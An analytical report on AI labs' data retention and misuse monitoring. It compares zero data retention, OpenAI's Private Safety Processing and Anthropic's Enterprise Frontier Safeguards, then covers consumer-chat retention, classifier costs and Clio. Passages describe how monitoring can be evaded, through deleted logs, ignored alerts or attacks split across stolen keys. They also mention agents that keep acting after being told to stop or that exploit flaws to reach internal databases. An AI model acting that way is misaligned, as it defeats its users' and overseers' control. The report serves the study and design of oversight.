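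The news organisations went further in July 2026 and asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had obstructed the release of datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also accused the company of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company in litigation can therefore get into trouble for deleting logs as well as for keeping them. At the start of November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

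For business customers, the OpenAI case is good evidence that a court can make a lab keep logs for much longer than 30 days. It is weaker evidence that their text will end up with an opponent's lawyers, since the 20 million conversations OpenAI had to hand over included no API traffic. A court might go further in a dispute where a company's own prompts were the evidence. Zero data retention at the lab would then help only partly, because the court could also demand any records the company had stored itself.

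### What the lab can still see

ZDR removes the stored text, but the lab can still check customers before they get it and check each request as it arrives.

A customer needs the lab's approval before it can have zero data retention (ZDR). At Anthropic, an Enterprise customer cannot switch on ZDR for Claude Code from its own settings. The account team submits a request, Anthropic confirms the customer is eligible, and an audit log records the change. If the customer later creates a second organisation in its account, it has to apply again. Anthropic's help pages on ZDR do not list the criteria, so it is hard to tell how much of this is a safety check and how much is a sales process.

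After a customer is approved for zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic still runs its live classifiers and keeps their results. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually.

Labs also collect metadata, which describes how a service is used rather than the content sent through it. On Claude Code, for example, Anthropic can keep usage statistics under ZDR if a customer enables metrics logging. In *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, Tom's Hardware found it hard to establish exactly what OpenAI's and Anthropic's metadata contains. OpenAI told customers that it used the data to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic said its metadata was aggregated and anonymised. When a lab doesn't fully explain its metadata, customers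 have a harder time judging what "zero" data retention covers.

The arrangement has several exceptions:

- **Suspected child sexual abuse images.** US law requires AI providers to report apparent abuse material. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag, for manual review and reporting, even for ZDR customers.
- **Other legal duties.** Anthropic reserves the right to store inputs and outputs where it needs to in order to comply with the law.
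- **Flagged sessions.** Anthropic may keep their text for up to two years, as it does for other customers.
- **Features that need storage.** Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. ZDR does not cover either, and on the older form of ZDR the API does not necessarily block a request that uses an uncovered feature.
- **The wrong login.** If a developer at a ZDR company signs in to Claude Code with a personal account, the arrangement does not apply. Administrators can restrict Claude logins to the company's own organisation.

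The exception for flagged sessions matters most for misuse, but the text most likely to trigger a cyber classifier includes the work of the customer's own security team, such as a description of an unfixed hole in its systems. A false positive could therefore leave some of a company's most sensitive text on Anthropic's servers for two years. OpenAI's version of ZDR differs on this point, because the only stated exception to its promise that staff cannot review ZDR content is for child abuse images.

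### Can approval replace a log?

The main objection to relying on approval is that it happens only once. A lab may correctly judge that a hospital is real and has a good compliance department, but still know little about an employee who turns to fraud two years later or someone who steals the hospital's API key. Willing reported that Anthropic repeated its warning about stolen customer credentials even as it retreated from the June rule.

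Customers reply that they monitor their own staff. A bank knows which employee was logged in and whether that person's job includes testing systems for weaknesses. It can look at their other activity, call them into a meeting or dismiss them. A reviewer at the lab sees only a worrying prompt from an account in the bank's name and has to guess whether it is legitimate. The bank is probably better placed than the lab to catch a dishonest or careless employee, provided that it checks. Anthropic's API incidentally makes this a little easier. It rejects requests sent directly from a web browser by organisations with zero data retention, so their web applications have to send requests through the organisation's own back end, where it can log them.

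The reply is much weaker for a stolen key. The thief sends requests directly to the lab from another computer, bypassing the bank's systems. The bank may notice an unusual bill, but it never receives the text, and the lab keeps little of it under ZDR. Software vendors are also in a weaker position, because their users are members of the public or other firms' employees. A vendor can monitor these users' accounts, but it has no manager to contact about them.

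The argument that customers can monitor their own users is more convincing from some customers than from others. Large banks have security teams whose job is to read logs. A twenty-person company that obtained ZDR to reassure its clients may have nobody doing this, and Anthropic's help pages on ZDR don't mention any requirement that customers keep their own logs. The argument would be stronger if approval for ZDR included a check that the customer monitors its users.

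### How customers responded to the June rule

Microsoft restricted employee use of Fable 5 within a day of its release. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), citing The Verge, gave the new retention requirements as the reason. The restriction kept Fable 5 off the list of models available to employees in internal versions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, while company lawyers reviewed the terms. Employees could still use the other Claude models, which the Free Press Journal reported were under zero data retention. Microsoft was meanwhile offering Fable 5 to its cloud customers. A company can reasonably sell a product on terms it would not accept for its own source code, but the restriction was still bad publicity for the model.

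Other companies objected too. An adviser to businesses whose firm works closely with Anthropic described an "almost allergic reaction" among customers to Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*. This is one anonymous source, but later reports gave names. 李, in *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information from September, described how several companies had limited their use:

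- Palantir, a data analysis company, stopped offering Fable to customers through its platform and demanded a ZDR guarantee that Anthropic could not revoke.
- Nvidia used Fable for less sensitive work such as open-source software, and its own models for core tasks such as supply chain monitoring.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, barred employees from using it in work on proprietary cybersecurity software.
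- A large US utility abandoned plans to test it on core power infrastructure after Anthropic refused irrevocable ZDR, but continued using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources.

Most of these companies sorted their work by sensitivity and used Fable, or at least Anthropic, only for the less sensitive part. Anthropic's workspace settings allowed roughly this. As a result, the 30-day log was missing some of the use that Anthropic had most reason to watch, such as work on cybersecurity tools and power systems.

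Some of the anger was about intellectual property rather than secrecy. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned companies that making AI useful requires them to reveal proprietary knowledge, on top of the money they pay for it. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, gave a similar warning. Forlini reported fears that labs would build products to compete with their own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they do not train on enterprise data. Nadella and Karp also had products to sell. According to 李, Microsoft was pitching a system that runs entirely on private servers to at least one of OpenAI's large customers.

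OpenAI took advantage of the dispute with a post on 19 August that presented ZDR as "a clear promise" to eligible API customers. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI said that some recent frontier models had come with retention requirements that conflicted with many organisations' security obligations or commitments to the people they serve. It also previewed a system for finding misuse across requests without giving its staff access to the text. Palantir later got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under ZDR. The ZDR offer was for businesses, and Axios noted that it changed nothing for users of OpenAI's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans.

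Anthropic relaxed the rule at the start of September, less than three months after introducing it. It announced that customers would be able to hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, and that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until this was ready. Before the change, Anthropic had spoken to more than 100 enterprise customers and consulted the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members, according to The Stack, include the security chiefs of several major US financial institutions. Anthropic reported that the companies generally understood why retention helped safety, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it.

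The retreat suggests that a lab has limited power to impose monitoring on its best-paying customers when a rival does not impose it too. These customers could stay on older Claude models, buy from OpenAI or, in Nvidia's case, use their own. Anthropic had predicted as much in its August risk report. It is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost to the rule, because Willing reported that the company was also responding to complaints about price and safeguards, and Fable 5 had been offline for part of the summer. Large customers gained control over where the text is stored, while individual subscribers gained nothing. Anthropic still requires monitoring under the new scheme and kept the right to withdraw the option of customer-held storage.

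A law that bound every provider could remove the competitive pressure. China already has such laws, according to the lawyer You Yunting in *Anthropic发布Mythos级模型后微软限制员工使用* (虎嗅网, 2026). The country's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, and its rules on AI-generated content require providers to review inputs and outputs and to report illegal material. He concludes that Chinese providers cannot offer zero data retention at all. He advises sensitive customers to run an open-source model themselves or to negotiate a contract with narrower review rights and faster deletion.

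American companies are also considering self-hosting, which is the best argument for offering ZDR from the standpoint of misuse detection. A bank with ZDR still sends every request through the lab's classifiers, while a bank that runs an open model on its own servers sends the lab nothing. A retention rule strict enough to drive customers away could therefore leave labs able to check less use than before. The drawbacks of self-hosting limit how many companies will switch. Forlini notes that open models take more technical expertise to run and may lack the leading labs' most advanced capabilities, and Rob Gregory, the security chief of the advisory firm Optiv, described the choice as "trading control for responsibility".

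## Logs held by the customer and read by machines

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed customer-held monitoring, in which the customer controls the logged text or its encryption keys and the provider's automated systems scan the text for misuse. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, after many large customers had objected to the company's 30-day rule.

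Both companies promise that software will look for misuse spread across many requests without their employees reading the text. The schemes seem to differ in who learns about an alert, which matters most when the customer is the one misusing the model.

### One request through Private Safety Processing

Suppose an engineer at a software firm with zero data retention (ZDR) asks an OpenAI model about a weakness in a remote-access product. The request still goes to OpenAI's servers, because the model runs there, and OpenAI's existing checks still assess it individually. OpenAI says the text then stays on infrastructure that the firm controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that the firm holds and OpenAI's staff do not.

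Automated systems then read the exchange alongside related ones. OpenAI wants them to catch people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or present threats as routine research, as well as agents that keep acting after the user has told them to stop. The August post does not explain whether this software runs on the firm's machines or sends the text to OpenAI's, or what it keeps between scans. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research observed that it must keep something, because a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining information. Any summary it keeps of the firm's requests is also sensitive.

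If the engineer's questions together look like an attack, the firm gets the full alert. OpenAI gets a safety signal with a category and a severity but none of the conversation. It can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the text even then. The firm investigates with its own records and can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text to appeal, explain legitimate work or help with an investigation.

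In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Bloomberg named Microsoft and Databricks among them. OpenAI planned to start rolling the system out and publish a technical white paper in September. It is unclear whether OpenAI did either on time, or how many customers now use the system.

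### One request through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

When a bank that has turned on all of EFS sends a request to Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's own API, the data used for monitoring goes to the bank's cloud account, for example to storage on Amazon S3. Anthropic's documentation calls this data Sealed Safety Data. When Anthropic describes text as "not stored" under EFS, it means that Anthropic does not store it. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has reached the customer's storage. The bank encrypts the data with its own keys, decides who may open it and keeps the audit log.

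Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic says they look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case. The bank's security team can collect it from the bank's storage or through an API, and feed it into the software it already uses to gather warnings from other systems. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses. To find out what happened, the team would have to look up the text in the stored data or in the bank's own application records.

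EFS customers can separately turn on their own storage, their own encryption keys, and fully automated review, which removes Anthropic's human reviewers. A company that adds only a key appears to leave its text on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a workspace with a key must retain data, and the customer can never remove or replace the key once it is attached. A small firm with nobody to read alerts could sensibly keep Anthropic's reviewers.

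Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. Customers have to apply, and completing the form does not guarantee access (Anthropic, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*). The option became available in late November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*) and is still in public beta.

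Amazon runs the safeguards on Amazon Bedrock, and Google runs them on the version of Claude it manages, so the data never leaves their environments. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still "coming soon" when the beta opened.

### Features that stop working

Some of Anthropic's features need to store text, so they conflict with EFS. On the direct API, Anthropic blocks or disables several of them:

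- **Batch processing**, which handles large sets of requests in the background. The API refuses new batches.
- **Claude Managed Agents**, which runs agents on a customer's behalf. The service does not run sessions.
- **Message threads**, which save developers from resending a conversation with every request. The API rejects some of these requests.
- **Structured outputs**, which force an answer into a fixed data format. They stop working with Covered Models if the customer uses its own key.

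Batch processing and Managed Agents also stop working if a customer turns off only Anthropic's human review. EFS is stricter here than the older form of ZDR, which does not necessarily block batch jobs.

Other features still run but fall outside the arrangement, including file uploads, code execution and the connector that links Claude to outside tools. Anthropic keeps code execution data for up to 30 days. The newest versions of web search are also outside the arrangement by default because they run code to filter the results. Anthropic warns developers not to rely on the API to block requests that use these features. A developer could easily upload a confidential file believing that EFS covers it.

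User profiles, the labels a platform uses to show Anthropic which end user it is serving, are also outside it. Anthropic keeps them until the customer deletes them. This helps with misuse detection because a platform can keep its users' text in its own storage and still let the lab tell one user from another.

### What Anthropic learns from an alert

Anthropic is less clear than OpenAI about what it receives. It says in its announcement that flags "go directly to the customer", whose staff then take over. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud companies' staff can review the conversations. That restriction would not stop staff from seeing a Safety Case, which contains no conversation and, on the direct API, comes from Anthropic's own software. But Anthropic does not say in the announcement whether it receives a copy, or what it would do with one.

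Anthropic can presumably suspend an EFS customer like any other, since its penalties for breaking its rules include closing accounts. It also kept the right to withdraw customer-held storage. It is unclear whether a Safety Case could ever lead to either step. If Anthropic does not receive the case, it would have to act on something else, such as the results of its live classifiers or a complaint from a victim.

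It is also unclear whether Anthropic can keep flagged text. Anthropic reserves the right to hold flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years "even with ZDR", and on the same page it calls the new arrangement "EFS ZDR", so the exception appears to cover EFS customers. That seems to conflict with the promise that no copy remains after the transfer. One industry group quoted in the September announcement said that its members had helped define when a human may look at the data, which suggests that human review is sometimes allowed. A law firm considering EFS should make sure its contract states whether Anthropic can keep flagged text and when a human may read it.

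When a customer uses its own key, Anthropic can still keep evidence of misuse. In rare cases, such as when a safety review confirms severely harmful content, it re-encrypts that content outside the customer's key so that an investigation can continue without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes the record that the customer then receives within two business days. Anthropic makes a similar record whenever an employee views covered content, giving the employee's department and a reason but no name. *Access Transparency* does not mention EFS, but these records are switched on when a customer attaches a key it got through EFS.

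The table compares the two schemes as the companies and the press have described them.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Previewed in August 2026; rollout planned for September | Public beta since November 2026 |
| Who can use it | Eligible API and enterprise customers | Organisations that Anthropic approves |
| Where the text is | On the customer's infrastructure; OpenAI is developing a version with its own storage | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
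| Who holds the keys | The customer, including for text in OpenAI's storage | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What the monitor reads | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case, without prompts or responses |
| What the lab receives | Category and severity | Unclear |
| Whether the lab's staff can read the text | Only what the customer chooses to share, apart from suspected child abuse images | Not if the customer turns on fully automated review, with a possible exception for flagged text |
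| Who can act on an alert | The customer and OpenAI | The customer; unclear for Anthropic |
| Who runs the monitor on other clouds | Not described in the preview | Amazon on Bedrock; Google on the version it manages |

When OpenAI previewed its scheme, Gogia said the labs differed over custody. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and OpenAI to hold the alert. This description was out of date in less than two weeks, because Anthropic's EFS lets the customer hold the case and also sends the customer the alert. On paper, Anthropic may now learn less than OpenAI, although it previously kept more.

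### Checking that only machines read the text

A lab can still decrypt text protected by customer-held keys, because its software has to do so for the monitor to read the text, so the customer is trusting the lab to let only the monitor use that access. The customer can check its cloud provider's record of when Anthropic used the key, but Anthropic caches keys for short periods, so an individual read may not have its own entry.

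Anthropic's access records cover only human access. Automated scans leave no entry, so an empty record means that no employee has looked at the text, though the monitor may still have scanned all of it. Anthropic is also testing a signed, append-only log that customers can verify on their own computers. The log can prove that nobody altered an entry later, but not that every view produced an entry, because that depends on Anthropic's internal tools. The access records also don't cover Bedrock, Google-managed Claude or Microsoft Foundry.

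Confidential computing could provide stronger evidence. The processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator cannot normally read. With remote attestation, the processor also signs a statement identifying the software it has loaded. A bank could release its key only if that statement matched the monitor it had agreed to. If an engineer at the lab swapped in a program that copied out the text, the statement would no longer match and the bank's system would withhold the key.

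Neither lab said in its announcement that its scheme works this way, but OpenAI is at least exploring the idea. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such techniques give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because labs change their detectors whenever they learn of a new attack, and the customer has not yet checked the new version. Attestation also cannot show that the approved program is good at finding misuse.

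### The customer who reviews itself

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. Under ordinary ZDR, a bank never sees the requests that a thief makes with the bank's stolen API key. Under EFS, those requests should end up in the bank's storage with all the others, and a Safety Case should prompt the bank to review them. The thief probably doesn't have the login to the bank's cloud account, so erasing the evidence would take a second break-in.

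Anthropic says that EFS can also detect an agent that exceeds its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The company running the agent wants to know about this and is best placed to stop it. It also makes sense to send a large company alerts about a dishonest employee, as long as someone other than that employee reads them.

If the organisation itself is the abuser, the alert goes to the people it is about. They can ignore it, or they can adjust their campaign over time by tracking which behaviour triggers an alert and which doesn't. Private Safety Processing has the same weakness because customers receive its full alerts, but with that system OpenAI also receives the category and severity and can cut off the account. A lab could withhold alerts from a customer it suspects, though neither announcement mentions such an exception.

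Anthropic replies that enterprises have long monitored their own staff, and that their reviewers are already trained and cleared to see confidential material. This is a good answer for the banks that helped design the scheme, but for other customers the scheme relies heavily on the approval process. A criminal group is unlikely to pass as a large bank like Wells Fargo, but it might set up or buy a small software company with a clean record. Neither lab has announced a requirement that customers respond to alerts within a set time.

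Several of the companies that endorsed EFS sell software to other businesses, which creates a more ordinary version of the problem. Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer, said that under EFS its customers' data and identities would always stay with it. If one of those customers misused the product, Cognition would have to decide whether to cut off a paying client. It may well do so, but a vendor in that position has a financial reason to treat an ambiguous alert as a false positive, and the lab might not know there had been an alert.

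Anthropic could reduce this risk by receiving the category and severity of each alert, as OpenAI does, and requiring the customer to confirm within a week or so that somebody had looked into the case. An unanswered severe alert could then lead to human review or suspension. The customer would lose a little privacy, since a run of severe cyber alerts from a software company might suggest that the company had found a vulnerability in its product, but the alerts would reveal much less than the prompts would.

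### Missing logs

A customer who controls the storage can also delete the logs in it. Sabotage is probably less common than accidents, such as an administrator changing a permission or setting the storage to delete files after a day to save money. In either case, the monitor would have fewer logs to read.

Anthropic already refuses requests to Fable 5 from workspaces whose retention settings do not meet its requirements. A similar check could block access to the model whenever the monitor cannot reach the log. That would detect a storage area that has gone offline, but not one from which someone has deleted incriminating conversations. To detect missing or altered records, the lab could keep a hash of each exchange, a short code that changes if the text changes. The monitor would then report any file that disappeared or no longer matched its hash. Anthropic already keeps hashes briefly to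 help developers find out why a stored prompt was not reused, but neither it nor OpenAI has described using them to check that a customer's log is complete.

Encryption keys create a similar weakness. About an hour after a customer disables its key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data that the key protects. A bank needs this ability in case an intruder gets into Anthropic's systems, but a customer who has just read an alarming alert about itself could use it to stop an investigation. Anthropic can counter this with its procedure for preserving content outside the key. However, preservation normally follows a human review, which doesn't happen when review is fully automated.

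### Patterns across several customers

A lab that holds its customers' logs could link the parts of an attack spread over API keys stolen from five companies. If each company holds its own log under its own encryption keys, somebody has to decide whether the monitor may compare its findings across the logs.

Neither company has explained this publicly. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts as something it wants to catch, and Anthropic says effective detection has to correlate data across time and accounts. But "accounts" could mean the accounts of one company's employees, and a bank would probably object if software carried anything from its log into a competitor's. OpenAI's safety signals allow a crude comparison. If five customers all produce severe cyber alerts in the same week, OpenAI can see that, but it can't tell from the alerts' category whether they concern the same target. The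 comparison also requires each customer's share of the activity to be suspicious enough to trigger an alert, and the attacker split up the work to prevent that.

Claude's availability on several clouds divides the evidence further, because Anthropic, Amazon and Google each run their own monitoring. The three could share technical details, such as the network addresses behind an attack, but they have not announced any agreement to do so for EFS.

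### Appeals without the evidence

Suppose a security company tests its own products with an OpenAI model, and the monitor reports severe cyber activity. OpenAI sees the category and severity, but not the contract authorising the test or the comments in the code that show whose product it is. If OpenAI suspends the account, the company can appeal, but must then choose between disclosing its unfixed vulnerabilities and staying locked out.

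OpenAI describes sharing as the customer's choice, but a company that depends on the model is not entirely free to refuse. A law firm may be unable to share the text without its client's permission. OpenAI also needs a way to confirm that the text it receives is the text that triggered the alert, because a dishonest customer could edit it first. Hashes would also help with this check.

Anthropic avoids much of this problem if only the customer reviews a Safety Case. The security company's staff would recognise their own test and close the case, and no account would be at risk. This means that false positives harm an honest customer less under EFS than under Private Safety Processing, but also that a dishonest customer has less to fear from correct alerts.

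Customers also take on more of the investigative work. Gogia said of OpenAI's scheme that ZDR moves the forensic burden without removing it. Gogia added that Private Safety Processing is not a record for investigations, and that OpenAI does not claim it is. A company that receives an alert but kept poor records may be unable to clear its employee or prove what a thief did.

### What the labs have not shown

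Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, or cites an outside audit. The Next Web noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's main claim, that the system finds patterns across requests without an employee reading them.

The strongest public support for EFS comes from customers, and most of it is about who holds the data. Wells Fargo's endorsement is typical: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The companies that Anthropic consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider systemically important for the world economy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. They can judge whether the storage design meets their obligations, but they have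 no obvious way to know how much misuse the monitor misses.

Their support still matters for detection, because a monitor can only find misuse in traffic it reads. Under the June rule, several companies kept their most sensitive work away from Fable. One firm quoted in the September announcement said EFS lets it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it could not before. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that banks and hospitals might find models with this kind of monitoring easier to adopt, depending on the details and their regulators. Even a mediocre monitor improves detection if these customers would otherwise use ordinary ZDR or run a model on their own servers.

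EFS also keeps one of the main benefits of a log, because the provider can in principle run a new detector over the stored window without any of its staff reading the text.

A fair test would be relatively easy to design. An outside group could stage several campaigns, each spread over dozens of harmless-looking requests, and run them through a per-request classifier, customer-held monitoring, and an ordinary log that the lab's staff can read. Comparing the first two results would show how much the new schemes improve detection under ZDR, and comparing the last two would show how many more attacks are missed when customers keep their privacy. Some of the campaigns should come from a customer that deletes files and ignores its alerts.

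Pogorelec reports that EFS data is not used to train models or classifiers, so if a new kind of attack appears only in an EFS customer's log, Anthropic cannot train a detector on it unless the customer volunteers the text. Anthropic may, however, train its detectors on individual users' flagged conversations. Improvements to the monitor that protects EFS customers may therefore depend on examples from individual users, who have less control over their logs.

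## Monitoring and privacy for free and individual accounts

Organisations can hold their own monitoring logs, but people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through a personal account cannot. According to The Next Web, zero data retention (ZDR) has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. The provider stores what personal-account users write, and its staff may read some of it, but it often knows these users only by an email address, a phone number or a payment card. By contrast, a lab that serves a bank with ZDR knows exactly which bank it is dealing with but keeps almost none of the bank's text.

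### What the consumer apps keep

The table compares the terms for personal accounts in late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's retention page for individual users, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
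| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days | Gone within 30 days | Chats that a person has reviewed stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days, for safety | No separate period given | 72 hours |
| Kept for longer | Chats needed for security or legal reasons; chats already separated from the account | Flagged chats, up to 2 years; chats sent with feedback, 5 years | Data needed for security or to prevent abuse; chats sent with feedback, up to 3 years |

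Ordinary chats can be stored for years, so investigators can look much further back than they could in a 30-day API log. But someone who deletes each chat after using it leaves only about a month of text, much like an ordinary API customer, unless a classifier flags the chat first. The long histories probably belong mostly to people who have no reason to delete anything, and most of the loss of privacy falls on them.

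Temporary chats are not fully private. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may still use safety-related details from earlier conversations, even if the user has turned memory off. Google's 72-hour retention period is the shortest in the table. A free user who changes one setting gets a shorter standard period than a paying developer, whose Gemini API traffic Google keeps for 55 days. Google's reviewers can still look at the free user's chats to protect the company, its users and the public.

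At OpenAI, authorised staff and contractors may open personal chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle a legal matter, or improve the company's models. Users can opt out of having their chats used to improve models, and OpenAI logs every access. Anthropic's most detailed promises about human review, such as an access log that reviewers cannot alter, appear in its article on Covered Models, in a part addressed only to organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic may follow the same procedure for everyone, but its retention page for individuals doesn't promise this.

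### What the provider knows about the person

Some users don't have an account. OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* explains that a logged-out visitor can hold one conversation at a time and loses it when the session ends. OpenAI trains on these chats by default. Visitors can opt out, but the setting applies only to that browser and resets when they clear their cookies. In Europe, OpenAI offers logged-out use only in the UK. Willison noted that when OpenAI introduced logged-out use in 2024, it blocked prompts and answers in a wider range of categories than for signed-in users. This is sensible because stricter filtering partly makes up for not knowing who is asking. Google also allows signed-out use of Gemini. It processes data such as the visitor's IP address and browser type, but does not link the chat to a Google account.

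A phone number gives the provider a little more information. If a user permanently deletes a ChatGPT account, OpenAI removes the number from its system after 30 days, but it does not promise this for accounts it disabled for breaking its rules. OpenAI can presumably recognise a banned user who returns with the same number, but not one who buys another SIM card.

Providers also estimate users' ages from their behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they are active and the age of the account. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, OpenAI adds protections, including some against graphic violence and sexual or violent roleplay. Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* says its estimate uses information such as a person's searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch.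 Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s to use Claude. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that in December 2025 the company announced a system to flag suspected minors and deactivate their accounts. SQ Magazine reports that users can prove their age through Yoti, an age-checking company, for example with a selfie.

With these systems, a provider can infer a lot about someone it cannot name, and even a formal age check may not reveal the name. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can send a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimated age but never sees the document.

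### The cost of screening

Free users pay nothing, although OpenAI earns some money from advertising in ChatGPT. Providers therefore can't spend much on checking each conversation, and their staff can read very few. Reviewing 100,000 conversations at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours.

Software is much cheaper, but the price depends on how it reads. When a language model acts as the monitor, the main costs are the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets out:

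cost = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × tokens written)

The prices vary roughly tenfold across models. Rereading also raises the cost. In a conversation of 20 messages of 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 4,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every new message reads 42,000. The provider can avoid some of that processing by reusing earlier computation.

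Anthropic has published the overhead of several generations of its constitutional classifiers, which it trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 conversations sampled from Free and Pro users.

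That version checked prompts and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer in a way that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic's next design, the exchange classifier, read both together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this brought "a 50% increase in compute". The underlying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), measures that increase against the compute used by the earlier classifiers, not by Claude itself, and the earlier classifiers used only a fraction of the total.

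Cunningham and colleagues then used a linear probe to reduce the computation required. As a model produces each token, it computes internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for harm. For one 27-billion-parameter model, they estimated that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

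In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic tested the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

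Other companies have published figures too. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what the tool reads, and sometimes lets it finish its check after the user has begun to receive an answer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe at the AI company Reflection AI. The published figures measure different things:

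| System | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First constitutional classifiers | 23.7% | Extra compute compared with running the model alone |
| Exchange classifier | 50% more | Classifier cost compared with the previous classifiers |
| Two-stage classifier without a probe | 72% less | The same comparison |
| Final system with a probe | 96.5% less | The same comparison |
| Final system with a probe | About 1% | Extra compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
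| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner | Up to 16% | Safety reasoning's share of total compute in some launches |
| Reflection AI's cyber probe | 0.6% | Output lost with 64 simultaneous users, when the probe has an extra graphics processor |

The 1% figure probably understates the cost of screening a free service. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so fraud, malware and other harms need additional checks. The larger classifier also costs the same whichever model it monitors, so it makes up a larger share of the total cost if a lab serves free users a smaller, cheaper model. Still, these results suggest that a lab can afford to screen every free message once. Investigating a user's activity over several weeks costs more, and human review has to come last.

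### Clio and aggregate analysis

Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude without having staff read through individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
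3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes groups that still reveal private information.

Analysts then see the groups on a map and can sort them by size, growth or safety score. A run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the original mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

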